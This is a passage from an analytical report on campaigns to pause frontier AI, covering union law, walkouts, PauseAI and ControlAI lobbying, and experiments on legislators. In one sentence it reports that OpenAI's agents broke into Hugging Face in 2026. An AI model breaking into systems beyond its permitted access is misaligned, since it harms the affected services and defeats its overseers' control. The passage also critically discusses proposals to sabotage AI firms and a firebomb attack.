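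In Britain an employer can sue a union over a strike unless the dispute is between workers and their own employer and mainly concerns matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. Parliament ended protection for sympathy strikes in 1990, and strikes against government policy have no protection either. But a union can sometimes turn a political objection into a dispute about working conditions. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, but Lord Denning suggested that they could have acted lawfully by first asking for a contract term that excused them from such broadcasts. DeepMind's staff want a similar right to refuse work. Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a dispute, so judges might not protect a strike for contract terms that would in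 effect halt all frontier research.

Workers have one legal advantage over their employers, because they can agree among themselves to withhold what they sell. US antitrust law bars competing companies from agreeing to hold back production, since customers would pay more for less. Congress exempted strikes from that law, starting with the Clayton Act of 1914, on the view that labour is not a commodity. A single worker has little power to bargain with a large employer and can gain more only by combining with others.

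AI companies have already met this difficulty. On 4 September 2026, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate, saying that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke in favour of slowing down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed, and matching public statements are not enough to prove it. But the risk of paying damages may make the companies' lawyers wary of the detailed talks that a slowdown would need. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver.

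Employees of all four companies could lawfully form one union and bargain over their working conditions. They could also petition the government together, as they did in July. Their legal position would be weaker if they arranged a stoppage with their managers, because a union can lose its antitrust exemption when it combines with employers to restrict a market. Staff therefore cannot simply make the agreement that the law forbids their employers to make. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover a strike over global safety, since courts have developed it mainly for workers who pursue their own interests as workers.

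### Could job loss turn labour movements towards a ban?

Workers outside the AI industry may have a stronger motive to stop it. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, start from a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They argued that preventing small AI accidents might lower the chance of a ban on dangerous research, because the public would see less reason for one, and that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that this would expose people to serious harm for an uncertain benefit, and that there might be no warning before a catastrophe. They propose to use job loss instead:

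1. AI replaces workers in many industries faster than they can retrain.
2. Workers see a common cause for their losses and become angry.
3. Unions, along with small businesses that AI also threatens, demand limits in many countries at once.
4. Governments agree on an enforceable international ban on frontier research, which also protects against extinction.

The argument depends on rapid job losses. If jobs disappear gradually, new ones appear, governments calm people with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a time, and even oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

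They concede that this is ethically dubious, but think it better than exploiting accidents, since society already lets firms replace workers with machines. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could make things worse, because skilled people without work might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. They answer that slowing automation is hardly feasible before workers feel threatened. They add that a ban on using AI would let research continue, and that if the ban ended suddenly, the result would be more dangerous than gradual adoption.

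A recent petition at Google supports part of their argument. In July 2026 union leaders delivered 4,500 signatures from Google workers asking for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). That is more than three times as many people as signed *Pacing the Frontier* across all the AI companies, although Google's workforce is far larger than the group its organisers were recruiting from. Job security is evidently a good issue for recruiting workers, but the Google petition did not ask anyone to stop developing AI.

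Unions facing automation have usually bargained over its terms rather than tried to stop it. In 1960 dockworkers on the American Pacific coast accepted new machinery in exchange for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. The Hollywood writers also bargained over how studios could use AI. An office worker whose job is at risk benefits from a pension or a rule that employers may not replace her, and gains little more if a laboratory also stops research. The Luddites, whom Sterri and Skjelbred cite as an example of workers' anger, broke machines in the 1810s, and the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

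The order of events is another problem. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before dangerous models, because investors will want products that make money. They were counting on mass unemployment and feared that an accident might never come, but the accident came first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, when employment data still conflicted on whether AI was putting people out of work. Companies can also use their best systems to speed up their own research long before most offices adopt them.

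Their plan also needs labour movements in both leading AI countries. China has only one legal trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so Chinese workers could not organise an independent campaign for a ban. The movement could therefore put pressure on Congress but not on the Chinese government, and a membership body without Chinese members would have the same problem.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that people cannot easily lead a workers' revolt against automation after helping to speed it up. They suggest that some members of the AI safety community could encourage automation while others organise the workers, and acknowledge that the plan might fail if the public found out. A citizens' body that depends on trust could not take part in such a plan. It could work openly with unions on layoffs and safety, and would have good reason to start early, because workers who have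 already lost their jobs to AI can vote and march but cannot strike.

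## Mass walkouts: the school climate strikes and the 2026 walkout to freeze AI

When people who don't work for an AI company walk out of a classroom or an office, the company loses no money. A California student who walks out to protest against OpenAI may instead reduce her own school's funding, since the state pays school districts according to daily attendance. Unlike a labour strike, which costs the employer money every day, a walkout has to work through attention, recruitment and votes. Journalists report it, sympathisers see that others share their view and sign up, and politicians who want their votes may take an interest.

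A large crowd helps recruit conditional cooperators, who join once they see others joining. Protest also informs politicians, according to a model the political scientist Susanne Lohmann developed in the 1990s. Marching takes time, so turnout shows how much people care, and politicians discount the activists who would turn up for anything. If she is right, a badly attended walkout can leave a campaign worse off than no walkout, because it suggests to legislators that few people care enough to miss a lesson.

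### The school climate strikes

Greta Thunberg was 15 when she sat down outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, three weeks before a general election. After the election she came back every Friday, and students in other countries copied her. The first worldwide strike, on 15 March 2019, drew more than a million people by the organisers' count. The strikes peaked between 20 and 27 September 2019, around a UN climate summit in New York, when organisers claimed that 7.6 million people took part.

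Nobody counted the whole week independently. In Berlin the organisers claimed 270,000 people and the police estimated 100,000. In New York, where the city let pupils miss school with their parents' permission, the organisers claimed 250,000 and the mayor's office 60,000. If organisers exaggerated everywhere as much as they seem to have done in Berlin, the worldwide total was

7.6 million × 100/270 ≈ 2.8 million,

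and with New York's ratio it was 1.8 million. Two cities are a poor sample, and officials sometimes count low, but even 1.8 million would be a remarkable number for a movement barely a year old.

The movement, which took the name Fridays for Future, had no paying members and no headquarters that could give orders. Local groups used the name, agreed on dates in online chats and put their events on a shared map. In August 2019 about 400 activists from some 38 countries met in Lausanne and agreed on common demands: keep warming below 1.5°C, make climate policy fair, and follow the best available science. National groups added their own demands, such as the German group's call for the country to stop burning coal by 2030. By taking its facts from the IPCC, the movement avoided most arguments about whether teenagers understood the climate. More than 26,000 scientists in German-speaking countries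 signed a statement that the students' concerns were justified.

The pandemic stopped the marches in March 2020, and they never regained their former size. In Germany, where the movement was strongest, organisers claimed 1.4 million people in September 2019, 620,000 in September 2021 and about 75,000 in September 2024. The first strikers had also left school, and war and energy prices had taken over the news. The movement's loose organisation made it easy to start a local group, but no group could stop another from speaking in the movement's name. In October 2023 the international group's social media accounts posted statements about the war in Gaza that the German group publicly rejected.

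### Did the strikes change votes?

On 20 September 2019, as climate strikers gathered outside, the German government announced a climate package that included a carbon price starting at €10 a tonne. The students called it far too weak. In December the Greens used their votes in the upper house to raise the starting price to €25. The government had planned the package before the strike, so the crowds that day did not cause it. But the government was under pressure partly because the Greens had nearly doubled their share of the vote in the European election that May, to 20.5 per cent, and earlier strikes may have helped them.

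*The Power of Youth* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the school climate strikes changed how people voted. The study combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with mobile phone data on people's movements to estimate how many people from each area had taken part. Students are more likely to strike where their parents already vote Green, so it used several statistical methods to separate the effect of the protests from an area's existing politics. Stronger local participation led to more Green votes in state and national elections during 2019 and after. Most of the strikers were too young to vote, but the study found signs that they had influenced their parents. Green politicians also posted more about the climate, and local newspapers covered it more.

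The study compares places with more and fewer strikers, so it cannot measure an effect that reached everyone through the national news. It also could not detect a nationwide backlash.

Rain offers another way to separate cause from effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain happened to keep people at home in some counties. If two counties were equally likely to get rain that day, but only one did, any later difference in their votes should come from the rally. Republicans did better in the dry counties at the 2010 election, and the researchers estimated that each additional protester brought them between seven and fourteen votes.

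That seems a large effect for one afternoon. The most likely explanation is that some of the people who came spent the next eighteen months organising, donating and persuading their neighbours. The method assumes that rain affected the election only through the rallies. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon later found that researchers had linked the weather to nearly 200 other things, any of which might also have affected the vote. However, one day's rain is less likely to have lasting side effects than a wet year.

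The German Greens and the Republicans were both in a position to win the votes of a movement's supporters. No large American party has adopted a halt to AI development, so if a student persuades her parents to worry about AI, they may have nobody to vote for. Protests would help most in races where the candidates disagree about a halt.

### 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable, an American non-profit, called the National Walkout to Freeze AI for a Tuesday two weeks before the midterm elections. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched the group in August. It wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner groups, including the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the Women's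 March and the consumer group Public Citizen. Before the walkout, it also listed 22 sites, most still without details. Of these, 19 were universities and colleges.

KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, and others walked out at Fordham University (News 12, *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout*, 2026). In Boston, the organisers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and MIT, at a two-hour rally outside the State House (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026).

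Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for Boston or the country. If 50 sites drew 25 to 100 people each, the total was 1,250 to 5,000. That is a guess based on very few sites, and one big rally would raise it a lot. Campaigners also marched in several cities on 14 November, and there is no reliable total for those marches either.

Students were willing to walk out that month. Twelve days earlier, people on more than 200 campuses had walked out to protest sexual violence, including hundreds at UCLA, according to the Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). That protest followed an alleged gang rape at Cornell University that had attracted national attention. A specific accusation probably moves people more than a general danger, though Irreplaceable was also only two months old.

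No member of Congress seems to have announced a change of position because of the walkout. The support that Irreplaceable quotes came before it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Six days later, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that the companies' race was a problem that "can easily be solved".

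In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable says it intends to bring unions, parents and religious leaders together behind a federal agenda in 2027 and to press candidates for their positions in 2028. It then wants to push a law through under a new president, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This timetable is probably realistic for Congress, but it means that a campaign to freeze AI "now" expects to wait more than three years, which is longer than the climate strikes took to lose most of their crowds.

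### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons. According to Irreplaceable, a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account leaves out the two years of work before the march and the five years between the march and a treaty.

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, wrote the original freeze proposal in 1980, calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends it to AI campaigners as a model because anyone could understand it and it bound both sides. Activists first put it on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts, where 59 per cent of voters approved it, although the same districts chose Ronald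 Reagan for president. Similar votes eventually covered about a third of the American electorate, and the proposal won almost everywhere. Its supporters included Catholic bishops and retired admirals as well as pacifists.

In August 1982, two months after the march, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. It passed a weaker one in 1983, which the Senate rejected, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984. In 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken over in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but it never got the freeze it asked for.

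The AI walkout differed from this model in two ways that matter more than its size. The nuclear campaigners marched after voters had approved the idea in local ballots, so politicians had evidence of support from people who would not march. AI campaigners could do the same, since many American states and cities let citizens put a question on the ballot. Forsberg also asked both superpowers to stop, whereas the demonstrators in Boston called for a national freeze, which invites the objection that China would continue developing AI.

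Irreplaceable's coalition is also narrower politically. Most of its partners are on the left, and it collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democrats and progressive groups. In Hendrix's polls, majorities of Americans were worried about the speed of AI, so there are probably conservatives it could recruit.

### The 3.5 per cent finding

Protest organisers often quote a finding by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, that no government has withstood a movement in which 3.5 per cent of the population took part. The United States has about 342 million people, so the threshold would be

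342 million × 0.035 ≈ 12 million.

Education International's *No Kings* (2025) reports that more than 7 million people, about 2 per cent of the US population, joined the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump on 18 October 2025. Education International's American member unions helped organise the protests. The 3.5 per cent threshold would require about 12 million people in the US, which is 2,400 times the turnout even if 5,000 people walked out over AI. Worldwide, it would require 287 million.

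The finding came from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak.

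Chenoweth's 2020 update, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Only 18 campaigns had passed the threshold, and 16 of them had succeeded. With so few cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 65 to 99 per cent. Most successful campaigns had never come near the threshold. Chenoweth also warned that the figure describes movements that were not aiming for it. They had usually organised for years before drawing large crowds, so a campaign focused on getting 12 million people into the street for a day may not get the same result.

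There is little reason to expect the number to apply to AI policy. Huge crowds bring down governments mainly because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, sometimes because their own relatives are in the crowd. A president doesn't need soldiers to refuse to regulate AI companies. Guinness World Records puts the February 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war at 3 million people, about 5 per cent of Italy's population. That count may well be too high, but the Italian government did not fall and went on supporting the war.

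A campaign for an ordinary law can also need far less than 3.5 per cent. Legislatures regularly pass laws that nobody has marched for. A senator who won by 10,000 votes has good reason to listen to 20,000 people in her state who will vote on AI alone, and much less reason to listen to a million in other states. How much voters in particular places care about the issue therefore matters more than the size of the national crowd. A campaign would learn more by asking voters which issues would change their vote than by counting the crowd.

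### Broad demands and narrow ones

The people who walked out in October wanted different things. A mathematics and computer science student at SUNY Purchase feared losing entry-level jobs to AI, and another student said that people could no longer write basic essays. A sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the last concerns systems that could endanger humanity. A politician can satisfy part of such a crowd with only a retraining scheme or a rule about where to build data centres, without slowing the development of more powerful models.

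Campaigners disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that talk of extinction will not bring even hundreds of people to a protest, but that talk of jobs, surveillance and children will. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Leicht replies that a movement about everything would drop the danger that matters most.

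Stop the AI Race, one of the walkout's partners, had tried the narrow approach earlier in the year. It asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined its July march in San Francisco because of this demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A company that believes it is in a stag hunt loses nothing by making this promise, so refusing shows that it would rather race.

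The group's March protest in the same city drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, according to Transformer. The October walkout, with its longer list of grievances, drew about two dozen. The comparison is not a fair test, because the March protest was on a Saturday and the walkout was on a working Tuesday, but it doesn't support the idea that a broader message draws a bigger crowd by itself. The groups in a broad coalition also have to bring their own members. The groups behind the walkout included a nurses' union and a climate organisation, and either could presumably have brought many more people than came to OpenAI that day.

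### One group's rash act

A small group can also damage a cause for everyone else in it. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed tactics from the British climate movement, ranging from pickets and slow marches to occupying AI companies' offices and sabotaging their computers. A commenter called this a case of the unilateralist's curse. If many people consider blockading OpenAI and most conclude that it would turn engineers against safety work and make the cause look crazy, the few who disagree will still go ahead, and the public will judge the whole movement by the result.

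The problem gets worse as a movement grows. Take 20 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful stunt is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them goes through with it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent,

although every group is right 19 times out of 20. The commenter's remedy was to consult more widely before acting. A federation could require it, for example by letting a chapter use the common name only for actions that several other chapters have approved. Fridays for Future had no such rule.

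The post's author asked whether the same objection would rule out protests against oil companies. The commenter thought not, because experts agree that carbon dioxide does harm but disagree about extinction from AI, and because early protests set the tone for later ones. That is fair, but caution has a drawback too, since a movement will hold very few protests if any group can veto them.

Nonviolent disruption may even help more moderate groups. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The rise is small, and something else that week might have caused it. Friends of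 the Earth also already had its own reputation, so people could easily tell it apart from the motorway protesters. The public does not yet know the AI groups that well.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the danger of extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, apparently unconnected with him, over shots fired at the house, and released them while the investigation continued.

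PauseAI condemned the attack and called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". Others who worry about AI quickly condemned it too. Many people outside the movement were delighted, and some Instagram users asked, under their own names, where they could contribute to bail.

That applause is poor evidence that violence would help. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests by black Americans between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent ones, he used rain again, since wet weather kept some cities calmer during the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, who were promising law and order. An attack on one executive is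 much smaller than a week of riots, but it lets a company talk about its security instead of its models.

Transformer suggests that warnings about extinction spread faster than any organisation that could turn people's fear into political work, and that more organising would therefore reduce violence. The climate movement offers some support for this, since decades of alarming forecasts have led to few attacks on oil executives. But it is only one movement, and few climate campaigners believe that a handful of named people may kill everyone within ten years.

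No movement can screen all its sympathisers. If one in 100,000 is prepared to use violence, a movement with a million sympathisers has ten such people, and any of them can join a public chat server. Organisers can, however, control what their own leaders say. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the work shut down.

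## PauseAI and ControlAI: how citizens' campaigns reach legislators

The October walkout reached legislators, if at all, through the news. PauseAI and ControlAI approach them directly. PauseAI organises volunteers to write to their own representatives and meet them, while ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers one at a time and then ask them to support a public statement. PauseAI thinks briefings alone will fail, because a politician may believe everything she hears and still do nothing if none of her voters mentions the subject.

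### How PauseAI governs itself

PauseAI's charter of 26 March 2026 calls for a pause on the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place. It says the movement is not against technology and does not want development to stop for good. Volunteers in a city can form a local group if the national chapter's lead or the global organising director approves. To become a chapter, the group must show that it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Every chapter adopts the same mission, values and public positions, which it can add to but not contradict. PauseAI sets recruitment targets, such as five sign-ups a month for a chapter with up to 20 active volunteers.

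Three paid directors decide strategy and spending, according to PauseAI's own description. A board approves the strategy and the yearly budget. Experienced volunteers can be invited to join an advisory council, whose members may argue with the directors but must accept their decisions. Nobody in this structure seems to be elected, whereas representatives of Amnesty's sections elect its board. This arrangement lets PauseAI revise its demands quickly and stops newcomers with other grievances from voting to shift the movement's focus away from catastrophic risks. But if the directors came to serve a donor or a company, the volunteers could only complain to the board or leave.

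PauseAI has little money. It spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, and estimates it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. National groups can apply to the global organisation for small grants, though PauseAI's *National Groups* encourages them to raise their own money. Only the French chapter, with more than 100 paying members, supports itself. In June 2026 the global organisation expected to run out of money in October. Fournes, its chief executive, then reported a significant donation that would keep it running longer. PauseAI wants to hire a fundraiser so that it is never again "one grant away from closing".

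Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the centre can revoke, and they pass important press requests to the communications director. Every member signs a code of conduct that covers PauseAI's events and online spaces, and breaches can be reported to a named contact. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* adds rules for protecting minors, including on the chat server.

The licence does not seem to cover PauseAI US, so although PauseAI can take its name away from a chapter in Belgium, it apparently cannot take it away from the group that uses it in Washington, where the name matters most. PauseAI US has three employees and works with the federation only informally. It campaigns for federal and state safeguards and for a treaty against building AI smarter than humans until people know how to make it safe. One of its staff defends its director's attacks on people at AI companies by arguing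 that their work is morally wrong. A critic whom the director had attacked wrote that he had asked both organisations to object and that both had refused. When readers asked why the two were separate, a colleague left the answer to Fournes, who was on leave.

### What PauseAI has achieved

PauseAI's best-known success is an August 2025 letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 63 British politicians signed. It accused the company of breaking its public commitments on AI safety. Reporting on the letter, TIME established that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK's organisers think the letter was at least partly responsible. That is plausible, because the letter made the earlier omission embarrassing, but the main evidence is that the access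 came after the letter.

Outsiders have confirmed that the London protests are growing. The largest had fewer than 50 people in early 2025 and about 300 in February 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the march of 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports only hundreds. The organisers estimate that attendance doubles about every seven months, and hope for a march of a million people after an AI disaster. Starting from 1,000, that rate of growth would take

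7 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 70 months,

or nearly six years. PauseAI has also had help. Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the present harms of AI, supplied about half the marchers in February.

After that march, people discussed AI in what the organisers called a citizens' assembly. PauseAI wrote that those who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant disputed this, saying that people at tables of about eight had listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisations had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The disagreement is a good reason for a citizens' body to let outsiders record its assemblies, since organisers can easily overestimate how much participants agree with them.

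PauseAI's lobbying has produced meetings but no law so far. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Eight members of the European Parliament attended PauseAI's conference there in February, and one, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the organisers but asked for more public support. In PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign, twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

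### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's, by Fournes's estimate, and it has concentrated on lawmakers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024. Staff explain why leading scientists think that superintelligence, meaning AI more powerful than any person, company or country, could cause human extinction. They then invite lawmakers to support a short public statement, and they publish the names of those who do. Supporters can also use an online tool to write to their own representatives.

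More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers have given their support. If all of them were briefed first, at least 155 of some 400 briefings, or about 39 per cent, led to support. The rate in Britain and Canada may be higher, because the 400 include briefings for Americans and Germans, or lower, because some supporters may have signed without a briefing. ControlAI did not leave a random group of lawmakers unbriefed for comparison, so nobody knows how many would have come to the same view on their own.

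The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Members of several parties have signed, so a cautious MP can add their name without seeming to side with the opposition. However, Australia's experience with the nuclear campaign's parliamentary pledge showed that it is easy to support a general statement.

The campaign then moved to a more specific demand. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets any backbencher propose a law in a short speech, though such bills hardly ever pass without government support. Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027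 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, and that the government did not consider the bill the right approach.

Parliament has at least begun to discuss the subject. PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, in December 2025. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 the Welsh MP was to call for limits on superintelligent AI and an international agreement. The following month, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced another debate. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a joint committee of MPs and peers wanted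 a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, though committees hear from many organisations besides ControlAI.

ControlAI has therefore done much of what PauseAI said briefings could not do by themselves. Lawmakers signed, proposed a ban and argued for it in public, but they did not persuade ministers. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, ministers could not agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI can say what would have persuaded them, but PauseAI's explanation, that few voters would punish the government for doing nothing, fits the events so far.

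### Appeals from left and right

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills to ban superintelligence were before legislators in both Britain and the United States by early September. The idea had gained attention the previous October through the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

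The demand for public support gives citizens a say, which most safety proposals do not, but the statement includes no method for measuring that support. A referendum in every country, a global assembly and an opinion poll could easily produce different results.

PauseAI had asked for much the same thing and attracted far fewer signatures. One reader wondered whether people agreed with a pause but did not want to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes replied that his group reached fewer people, since the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024. At that rate, PauseAI's entire budget since 2023 would have lasted about 13 days. He added that prominent scientists such as Bengio keep some distance from campaigners to protect their position in the middle, which is sensible but leaves the campaigners with fewer supporters.

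*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including PauseAI and ControlAI. Senators of either party can find a group they know among the other endorsers, which include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

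An organisation can sign on behalf of members who have never heard of the declaration, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how many people would write a letter or change their vote. But they give campaigners a way to reach those members. The teachers' union alone has about 1.8 million, an average of about 4,100 per US House district, though they are concentrated in a few states. If the union were willing to draw its members' attention to AI, it could reach many more people than any AI group could organise soon.

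### Experiments on legislators

Several political scientists have measured how contact affects legislators' votes by choosing at random which ones to contact and comparing their votes with those of the rest. Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures, whose members have few staff and represent fewer people than members of Congress do. The effects are probably smaller in a national parliament.

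In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, which included a tax rebate. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The survey covered only about 150 people per House district, so the margin of error was roughly 8 points, but the results were evidently still more accurate than legislators' own guesses.

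This result is encouraging for a global body because the people who pay for a survey don't have to live in the district. But Butler and Nickerson made legislators more responsive to public opinion, whatever that opinion was, so a survey on pausing AI would help the campaign only where voters wanted a pause, and could hurt it elsewhere.

Results also have no effect unless legislators look at them. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to see an online summary of their constituents' views on a range of issues. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico results may have had more effect because they concerned a vote the legislators were about to cast. A campaign would do better to send one page in the week before a vote than to build a website about public opinion on AI.

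Daniel Bergan tested a grassroots email campaign in New Hampshire, where health groups wanted a law against smoking in workplaces. Supporters emailed a random selection of legislators, who became roughly 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. But a member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,300 people, compared with nearly 800,000 for a member of Congress, so an email to a state legislator there probably comes from a neighbour.

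Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test in Michigan, using constituents' phone calls about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points. Michigan's districts are far larger than New Hampshire's, so the method doesn't depend on everyone knowing each other. However, neither bill had an opponent like the AI industry, and legislators could pass either one with little political risk.

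Political donations affect who gets a meeting. Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The group identified them as donors in its requests to a random third of the offices, and only as constituents in the rest. A member of Congress or chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5 per cent of the offices told about the donations, and in 2.4 per cent of the others. That is only about a dozen meetings, so the true ratio could be quite different from five to one. The experiment measured access, not votes. Still, volunteers who ask for a meeting as ordinary constituents should expect to see a junior aide.

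The evidence on briefings by professionals is mixed. In experiments in one state legislature, Adam Zelizer found that members who received a personal briefing on a bill were more likely to support it, and that colleagues who shared an office with them sometimes followed. This is encouraging for ControlAI, which collects supporters one by one. But when Zelizer, Matthew Camp and Michael Schwam-Baird randomised the work of lobbyists in four experiments in two states, they found no effect on what legislators did. Briefings seem most likely to work on a subject that a legislator has not yet considered, as AI was for most British MPs in 2024. They may achieve less once companies have briefed the same MPs.

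### Members who live somewhere else

None of these experiments tested letters from foreigners, but one compared people inside and outside a legislator's district. In Broockman's study of 6,928 American state legislators, a man with a name common among black Americans emailed for help with unemployment benefits, living sometimes in the legislator's district and sometimes in a distant city. Legislators who were not black were much less likely to answer when he lived elsewhere. Black legislators mostly answered anyway, so some politicians who care about a cause help people who cannot vote for them. A global body could look for such legislators to introduce bills, but it would need many others to pass them.

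A worldwide body would have few members in each legislative district. If it had one million members, distributed in proportion to population, about 41,700 would live in the United States, or 96 in each House district, and 8,400 in Britain, or 13 in each constituency. PauseAI UK hopes for 20 volunteers per constituency, which would take 13,000 people in Britain alone.

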